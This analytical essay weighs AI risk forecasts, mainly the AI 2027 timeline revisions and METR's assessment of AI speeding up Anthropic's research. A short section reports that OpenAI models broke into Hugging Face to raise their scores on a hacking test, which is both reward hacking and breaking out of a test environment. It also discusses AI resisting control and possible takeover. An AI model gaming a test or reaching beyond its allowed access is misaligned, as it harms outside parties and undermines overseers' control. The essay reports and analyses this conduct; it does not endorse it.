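OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse. It did not say that GPT-2 might kill anyone, though people still mock the idea that such a weak model was dangerous. In an open letter in 2023, thousands of people called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Later that year, many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. Neither text included a date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton estimated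 that year that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043.

Other warnings were worse. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a policy organisation, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations as possible threats to humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released such a model for anyone to download. The report proposed rules and made no prediction, but its threshold was far too low. In 2024 a popular Twitter account responded to an experiment on Claude by warning readers that "you and everyone you love might be dead soon". The post didn't mention that the researchers had set up the situation in which Claude misbehaved, and one of them tried to correct the impression the post gave.

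One safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that met her standard. The search was not very thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared her views. It also covered only AI, which excluded a much better example of a false alarm: Yudkowsky's youthful warnings about nanotechnology, which *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* counts against him.

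A call for caution can be right even if nothing happens, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down. But this defence weakens with repetition. Suppose someone says of each new generation of AI that it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. They should expect any one release to be safe, but the chance of 20 safe releases in a row is only about 36%, and the chance of 50 is about 8%, so by then they should suspect that 5% was too high. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who warn about a single future threshold, which makes it harder to accuse them of crying wolf but also makes their claim harder to test. The advocate who made the search wrote in early 2025 that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years at most, it would be fair to say that the community had cried wolf.

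### The break-in of July 2026

Eight months after the critics' essay, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, apparently to raise their scores on a hacking test. This was much more serious than a rude chatbot because the target was a real company outside the test.

This evidence counts most heavily against the view that good behaviour is easy to train. It also weakens part of deBoer's argument. He wrote that almost no one thought current models could develop both the intention to break out of their computing environment and the superintelligence to take over the world. Models have now broken out, though nothing suggests that they could take over the world.

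The break-in does less to decide between the book and its critics. It may fit Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about AI that knows the rules and breaks them. But Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, and had predicted a period in which AI would sometimes resist control without being able to take over. Humans also cheat in exams. Neither side had said how likely such a break-in was or when to expect one, so neither can claim much credit for predicting it.

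The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study comes closest to recording opposing predictions made in advance. Worried participants thought it much more likely than sceptics did that, by 2030, AI systems would demonstrably seek resources or other means useful for almost any goal. One break-in in pursuit of a test score does not settle that question, but it is less surprising if the worried group is right.

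What developers learn from such failures will be better evidence than the break-in itself. If Barnett and colleagues are right, corrections should make intrusions rarer even as the models improve. If more capable models keep finding ways round each correction, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. A fair comparison requires counting attempted intrusions as well as successful ones, and adjusting for the growing number of AI agents in use.

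### Whom the charge fits

The charge applies more to the book's confidence in doom than to its concern about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares have some evidence that training produces behaviour nobody wanted. They have almost none on whether a superintelligence would kill *everyone*, and they say that nobody could test this safely beforehand. If so, a reader who starts out unsure has little reason to end up nearly certain. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws roughly this conclusion. It agrees that a theory of deep learning must make testable claims about existing systems. It is wary of high probabilities of doom because the arguments for doom differ so much, but doesn't treat that disagreement as a strong reason to dismiss the danger.

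Barnett and his co-authors would have to accept a similar limit on their own optimism. Barnett's estimate of "below 20%" in the 2024 exchange was still compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable in any other technology. He favoured going ahead because he expected AI to save and improve many lives, and because he doubted that a pause would make it much safer. The lack of a test for doom does not establish these judgements about risks and benefits.

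The charge also does not apply to the whole AI safety community. When Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would say the same of him, Barnett said no, and that he would not call Kokotajlo's detailed predictions about the next several years "unfalsifiable".

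## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions, 2025 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, publish forecasts with dates and probabilities, grade them, and explain any changes. Theirs is the best-documented example of people who expect an intelligence explosion publicly revising their views. In April 2025 they released their best-known work, AI 2027, a detailed story about the near future.

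Kokotajlo had published a similar forecast in 2021, called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he thinks the earlier forecast was mostly right. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

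In the new scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has coding agents good enough to speed up its own research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of the year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Meanwhile, China steals the leading model, and the United States and China race each other. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030.

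### The date in the title

The authors' median forecasts, the dates by which they gave an event a 50% chance of having happened, were later than the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, although he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, an AI that could take over a company's programming.

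A forecaster's most likely year can come well before their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

Writing a forecast as a story can also make its dates too early. Suppose a story has three steps, each with a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking a year. An author who picks the likelier length each time writes a twelve-month story. But the chance that all three steps go that fast is about 22%, and the three together take nearly 22 months on average.

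The details are even less likely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland guessed that the authors had given a 10% or 20% chance to the particular kind of goals their fictional AIs acquire. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against their general view, and the speed of events is a better test.

### From task lengths to an automated coder

AI 2027 based its dates partly on the trend in METR's time horizon. The authors guessed the length of task that AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers, and extended the trend to that length. For example, if AI can do 15-minute tasks today and the target is a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 13 times. At 4.5 months per doubling, that takes just under five years. They then adjusted for other influences, such as the help AI gives researchers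 along the way.

The forecasters later settled on a milestone called an automated coder. An AI company that has one would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to choose good ones and learn from the results, a skill called research taste. In the version of the model described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the next stage lasts until AI has as much research taste as the best human researcher. It is then a superhuman AI researcher and can do all the research.

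Progress after that depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. Economists compare much the same two forces when they estimate r in their growth models. In some of the simulations, superintelligence follows within months, while in others the explosion stalls until the company gets more chips.

### titotal and the shape of the curve

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the original model. The main technical objection was that the forecast depended heavily on the shape of the curve, and that the authors had little evidence for it. In many of the model's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

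In the 15-minute example, that assumption brings the working-year task forward from nearly five years away to less than three. The horizon then becomes infinite after 45 months, because all the doubling times together add up to ten times the first one. The forecast also depends much less on today's abilities. If AI could do only 15-*second* tasks now, steady doubling would delay the working-year task by 27 months, but shrinking doubling times would delay it by only five.

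AI 2027 justifies the steeper curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. Even if that is true, the curve might start to bend at a horizon of one hour or of ten years. METR's trend sped up in 2024, which could reflect either an early bend or AI speeding up research, which the model assumes separately. A modeller who uses the faster trend to justify both assumptions is counting it twice.

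The December 2025 model lets users choose a steady or even slowing curve, but the authors kept the steeper curve for their own forecasts. A reader of titotal's critique noticed that this setting still mattered in the new model. The authors responded more fully in August 2026, acknowledging that disagreement about the curve could lead to "vastly different predictions" and adding two methods that depend less on the curve.

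Their largest change in 2025, to a different part of the model, was to lower their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. This was the main reason the model's date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. They said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. Such a large shift from a change in method shows that the date was never very precise. Lifland had allowed for this in April 2025 by choosing 2030 for a superhuman coder when the model's date was December 2028.

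Many journalists reported the change as a retreat. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian article based on the Guardian's report, said the AI apocalypse was being postponed, though it also quoted Kokotajlo saying that his group's dates had been later than 2027 from the start. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the forecasters' old most likely years with their new medians.

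### Grading the first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that figure was a worse guide.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Companies launched AI personal assistants that few people used, as AI 2027 had predicted. METR's time horizon was in line with the forecasters' model but well behind a graph they had published, which they admitted contained an error.

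The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors estimated that AI was providing only 17% of the predicted boost to AI research, and the rest of the scenario depends on that boost. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up research.

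Grading by pace is also limited because it treats every shortfall as a delay. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% speed, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. But if AI progress were going to level off in 2028 without an intelligence explosion, 2025 might still have looked like a slower version of AI 2027. Kokotajlo says the method includes checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but to use that check fairly, a forecaster would have to specify beforehand how much divergence counts.

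By August 2026 the authors put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. They thought the scenario had been very accurate about early 2026, which it called "Coding Automation", but less accurate about the middle of the year, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as it had described.

### How the dates moved

The table gives the two main forecasters' median dates. Only dates for the same milestone are comparable. A superhuman coder is a slightly higher bar than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar than both.

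| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| February 2026 | No new date (grading of the scenario) | about 65% of predicted pace | about 65% of predicted pace |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
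| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast's milestones are easy to mix up. Observer, a business magazine, wrote in April 2026 that the authors now expected human-level AI between 2029 and 2032, but that range seems to be their forecast for the automated coder.

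*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes its earlier dates mainly to METR's time horizon growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the length of the tasks an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It rested on his judgement of what one model could do, so other people could easily have chosen a different length.

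*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August forecast, also used companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. On those assumptions, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes just over four doublings, or until May 2028. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, which is within the range of the evidence he cites, the date is about a year later.

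With Kokotajlo's settings, the full model gave similar dates whether he used time horizons, programming speed or revenue. He took this as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one because he had to guess the crucial numbers for each method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the authors may have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland used the same model and evidence but expected an automated coder two years later than Kokotajlo did. Brendan Halstead, the third author, expected one in January 2029, between the other two dates.

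### November 2026

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason was a new METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving at about 1.9 times its earlier pace and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was.

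凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that the group's simulation of the AI 2027 scenario does not reach 1.7 until about April 2027. If METR is right, actual progress is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Yet in August the group had judged AI's contribution to research to be well behind schedule. Either that contribution grew very quickly in the autumn, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

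Lifland and colleagues admit that the result was unlikely under their model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

A surprise that large is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this big 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if the true speed-up was smaller. Someone who thought a speed-up this big was 4% likely before the report should then think it 25% likely. If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, the probability rises to a little over 60%. The authors don't fully trust their model and had other evidence, so they could reasonably have started higher than 4%. But whether a surprising estimate justifies a confident date depends on how reliable they think METR's guess is.

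To get new dates, they kept the old model and discarded the simulated futures that did not match the new estimate. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. With Kokotajlo's settings, this method relied on fewer than one in 25 simulations from a model whose main predictions had just failed. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later. Simpler methods that extended recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods used data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They tried to work out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

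Other people who follow AI closely disagreed about how much had changed. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. He also complained that forecasters should have made much of this revision months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued for revising in the opposite direction. He cited data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which suggest that it handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, he wrote, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 had projected.

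### "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"

The November forecast applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the authors had been unclear about this. Their supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns caused by things like government action, but they had not thought much about such slowdowns, and some of them had assumed there would be none. They decided that future forecasts would describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

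Such a condition makes sense because people deciding whether to slow AI down need to know what would happen if they did not. A doctor may likewise predict that a patient will die without treatment, and nobody calls the doctor wrong if the patient takes the treatment and lives. But the doctor's prediction is credible because other patients have gone untreated, and there is only one history of AI to observe. The forecasters also want the condition to fail. Their November post calls for an urgent pause or slowdown, and if one happens, nobody will be able to check the 2027 forecast.

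The clause protects the forecast most if people interpret it after seeing the result. Suppose there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and one large company has paused its training for two months. A defender could call the pause substantial, and a critic could call it trivial. They could avoid the argument by agreeing beforehand on a threshold, such as the leading companies using a quarter less computing power for research over six months. The August wording protected the forecast even more, because companies almost never go as fast as is technically feasible.

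The rule must also apply when the forecast comes true. If a slowdown cancels the forecast when the date passes without a superhuman AI researcher, it should also cancel the forecast when one arrives on time for some unrelated reason. Otherwise, the forecaster will look more accurate than they are. The same applies to sceptics, since "not before 2040, barring a breakthrough" lets them call whatever proves them wrong a breakthrough.

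It would help if forecasters also gave a probability for the condition. If someone gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 50% chance of no slowdown, that implies at least a 30% chance that one arrives in 2027. The 30% forecast can be scored even if a slowdown happens. The probability of the condition also shows how likely the 60% forecast is to go untested.

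### Was the mechanism ever at risk?

*AI 2027* does very well on publishing predictions in advance, including the ones that failed, which is one of the standards for telling revision from insulation against evidence. Its dates could also turn out to be wrong, and its authors moved them later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. This is good evidence that they don't just postpone the date whenever they are disappointed. It is less clear whether anything that happened could have made them doubt that automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion.

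The December 2025 revision made a new, testable prediction that AI would speed up research only a little before it could do all the coding. This was the main reason the authors moved their dates later. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo said he was eager for real data to compare with this part of the model. If METR's estimate is right, the revision was a mistake and the older assumption of a larger speedup was closer to the truth. The authors acknowledged that their prediction seemed to have failed.

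November's result was a much weaker test of the mechanism than that suggests. Suppose Kokotajlo had previously given a 25% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and that a speed-up of 1.7 or more would raise this to 60%. Since he thought such a result only 4% likely, a lower one should have reduced the 25% to just 23.5%. This asymmetry is legitimate because he expected the lower result. But it means that an ordinary result would have barely changed his view, and only a much lower one, such as no speed-up at all, could have weakened it much.

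In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of an automated coder. In February 2026 his median for that interval was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one. If a company builds an automated coder in 2027 and three years of research at full speed do not lead to superintelligence, both should become less confident in a fast intelligence explosion, and Kokotajlo's confidence should fall further.

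## An outside measurement of AI speeding up AI research, November 2026

The estimate that led the AI Futures Project to move its dates into 2027 came from METR staff, who worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

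METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Improvements get harder to find, and progress depends partly on adding chips, so a company would need remarkable growth in some other input to speed up much. After seeing the evidence, most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

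### From benchmark scores to a rate

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Points on such an index mean little by themselves, but by Naam's rule of thumb, five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, if a company's score had been rising by 10 points a year and now rose by 19, its time horizon would have gone from growing fourfold a year to growing about fourteenfold.

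The 1.9 figure is a ratio, so it depends on the earlier rate as much as the recent one. If the company in the example had really been gaining 13 points a year, its 19 points would be an acceleration of less than 1.5 times. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which is usually easier than pushing the frontier forward.

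When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's old scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of the jump in scores that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, raised nearly the opposite worry, that Anthropic might optimise for its own internal tests. Outsiders can't tell which is right without access to those tests.

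Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only the noise in the scores, not the choice of method. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

The result also relies on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document Anthropic published about that model, had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the trend, but he thinks the internal scores rule out that reading.

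They also count against a prediction in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which said that later models might fall back to a slower pace if Mythos had done well because Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

On 20 November METR published further evidence, this time from public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Any such index has this difficulty partly because strong models approach full marks on the older tests, and a model that already gets 98% of the questions right has little room to show improvement.

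### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace is twice the old pace and the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace.

Speed-ups usually multiply, however, so AI's factor times the factor for everything else must equal 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in this sense, its factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which leaves 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for other causes. Starting from the benchmark figure of 1.9 gives about 1.7 by either method. This is why people quote 1.7 or 1.8 for AI's contribution, although the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between them. With the same 80% share, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would make AI's contribution only 1.24, and an acceleration of 3 would make it 2.6.

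METR says the 80% is a judgement. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they are hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had claimed for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal polls and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

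METR rules out training compute as the cause, but this leaves other inputs that money can buy, such as more researchers and more chips for experiments. Naam cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR saw figures on headcount and several kinds of computing, so it was better placed to judge, but readers have to trust its judgement.

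Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and seldom works alone. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. METR found people and AI systems jointly improving AI faster than people had before. It did not find recursive self-improvement as The Indian Express defines it, which is an AI system designing and developing its successor with no human intervention. The claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is ambiguous unless the speaker says which of these they mean.

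### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR could say when a conclusion depended on something it was not allowed to publish, but it says the redactions still leave the public relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Even the full evidence might not have settled the question, since researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

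Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". His reason is plausible, because a list of what had sped up Anthropic's research would help its rivals. Naam still calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and points out that OpenAI has published much more detailed data.

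Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities midway through, and that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

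A second METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the outside check was useful. METR compared the public and private versions of a report Anthropic issued in August and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL. Brinsa (2026) explains the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. This is below 2, but readers of the public version would probably not have known how close it was.

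The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed by the time of the November report. If the threshold refers to acceleration caused by AI, METR's central guess of 1.7 to 1.8 is slightly below 2, but the guess is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

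### Who should have been surprised

Anthropic had already been reporting an acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had made a calculation based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He found that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and Kwa's mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by a second person.

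Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's report suggests this was too low but does not prove it. If the overall acceleration is 1.3 and AI caused only a little more than half of it, AI's contribution is about 1.15 to 1.2, which is within his range.

Mowshowitz found neither of METR's main conclusions surprising and changed his own views only slightly. He thought people who changed their views a lot were right to do so but should have done so sooner, because the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. He asked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

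This is fair to anyone who had already believed Anthropic's 1.7, since a move to 1.9 should not bring a forecast forward by years. It is less fair to people who had discounted the company's figures because of their source, since they had good reason to change their minds when outsiders with access to the data reached a similar result. People can also easily claim afterwards that they were not surprised. Greenblatt looks worse than many others mainly because he had committed to a number.

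### Davidson's two updates

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of Forethought says he thinks many readers merged two separate lessons, one about how soon AI will do all AI research and the other about whether progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He changed his mind a lot about the timing, because AI was already speeding up research much more than he had expected and was also improving faster. He concluded that full automation must be closer.

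He changed his view of the intelligence explosion only moderately, after examining each step of the feedback loop separately. In that loop, more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

His largest revision was to his estimate of how much labour better AI supplies. Anthropic's effective research labour seems to have grown very quickly while its models gained only about two years' worth of progress on the index, so each point must have added more labour than he had thought. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of this when they judged in September that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining.

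Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the most extreme version of the objection that chips limit progress, in which extra labour hardly helps because researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments. Davidson finds a milder version more plausible, in which a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration only at several times today's pace. The report doesn't test this version or show whether companies would keep finding good ideas if they could no longer train ever larger models.

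Finally, if causes other than AI made progress faster, research effort may have been more productive than he had assumed. A sceptic who accepts that progress is faster but doubts that AI did much of it therefore has to conclude that AI research is easier to advance than they thought, which also makes an explosion more likely. They can avoid this conclusion only if Anthropic greatly increased some other input, such as hiring or computing power for experiments.

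Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". His reasoning is unusually easy to follow because he says what each piece of evidence is and isn't relevant to. But he gives no new probability, so readers can't tell whether "moderate" means five percentage points or twenty.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, gave three days of talks in November and discussed the situation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

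This fits poorly with the slow takeoff he expected in 2018. If AI systems took over in 2027, the world economy would not have time for the four-year doubling that his test requires, and his older forecast would have failed by his own standard. However, in 2021 he put the probability of a slow takeoff at 70%, so he had not ruled out a fast one.

How much his view has changed depends on how likely he thinks a takeover is. "Potential" could describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and either could lead someone to call for a pause.

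### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Naam objects that forecasters pay too much attention to benchmarks and too little to what AI does at work. In September OpenAI published monthly data for January to July on how often AI succeeded at tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI released a longer series with an updated method in November. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers and for faults in the AI's tools.

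Estimates of the length of tasks AI can handle, based on the capabilities index, are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times too long) and six hours for Google (41 times too long). The AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten reduces the gap from 33 times to three or four times, which is about two doublings. At the AI Futures Project's rate of one doubling every four months, that would delay its forecast by about eight months. Without the adjustment, the gap is five doublings, or twenty months. Either delay is modest if the gap stays the same size.

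Naam's more important claim is that the gap at OpenAI is growing. If so, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI could do research without people. But the gap could also grow because researchers choose what to delegate, and they may give AI harder sixteen-minute tasks as it improves. The measured success rate would then rise more slowly than the AI's ability.

A sixteen-minute horizon is compatible with METR's finding, because unreliable AI can still speed up research a good deal if people can recognise its failures quickly. Suppose a researcher gives a four-hour task to an AI that succeeds half the time. Explaining the task and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and when the AI fails, the researcher does the work in the usual four hours. The task then takes two hours and 15 minutes on average, which is about 1.8 times as fast as working alone.

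The same example shows why current progress may not lead directly to full automation. The researcher is still needed, and an AI left to run a project for months would have to notice and fix its own failures. Naam's data are more relevant to forecasts of full automation than to METR's estimate of what is already happening. The data also come from OpenAI and Google, so they can't show directly whether METR was right about Anthropic.

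### Did anyone say beforehand what would change their mind?

The clearest case came about seven months before the report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported to mean that AI would help the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. The author thought this very unlikely, but said that their timelines would be radically shorter if they believed it.

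METR's public report does not give a figure for this, but a rough calculation is possible. If research progress depends equally on labour and experiments, and the number of experiments stays fixed, making progress 1.8 times as fast takes about 3.2 times as much labour, and making it twice as fast takes four times as much. METR's central guess would therefore come close to meeting the Redwood author's condition. Nobody knows whether labour and experiments count equally, so the author could reasonably ask for better evidence before changing their mind.

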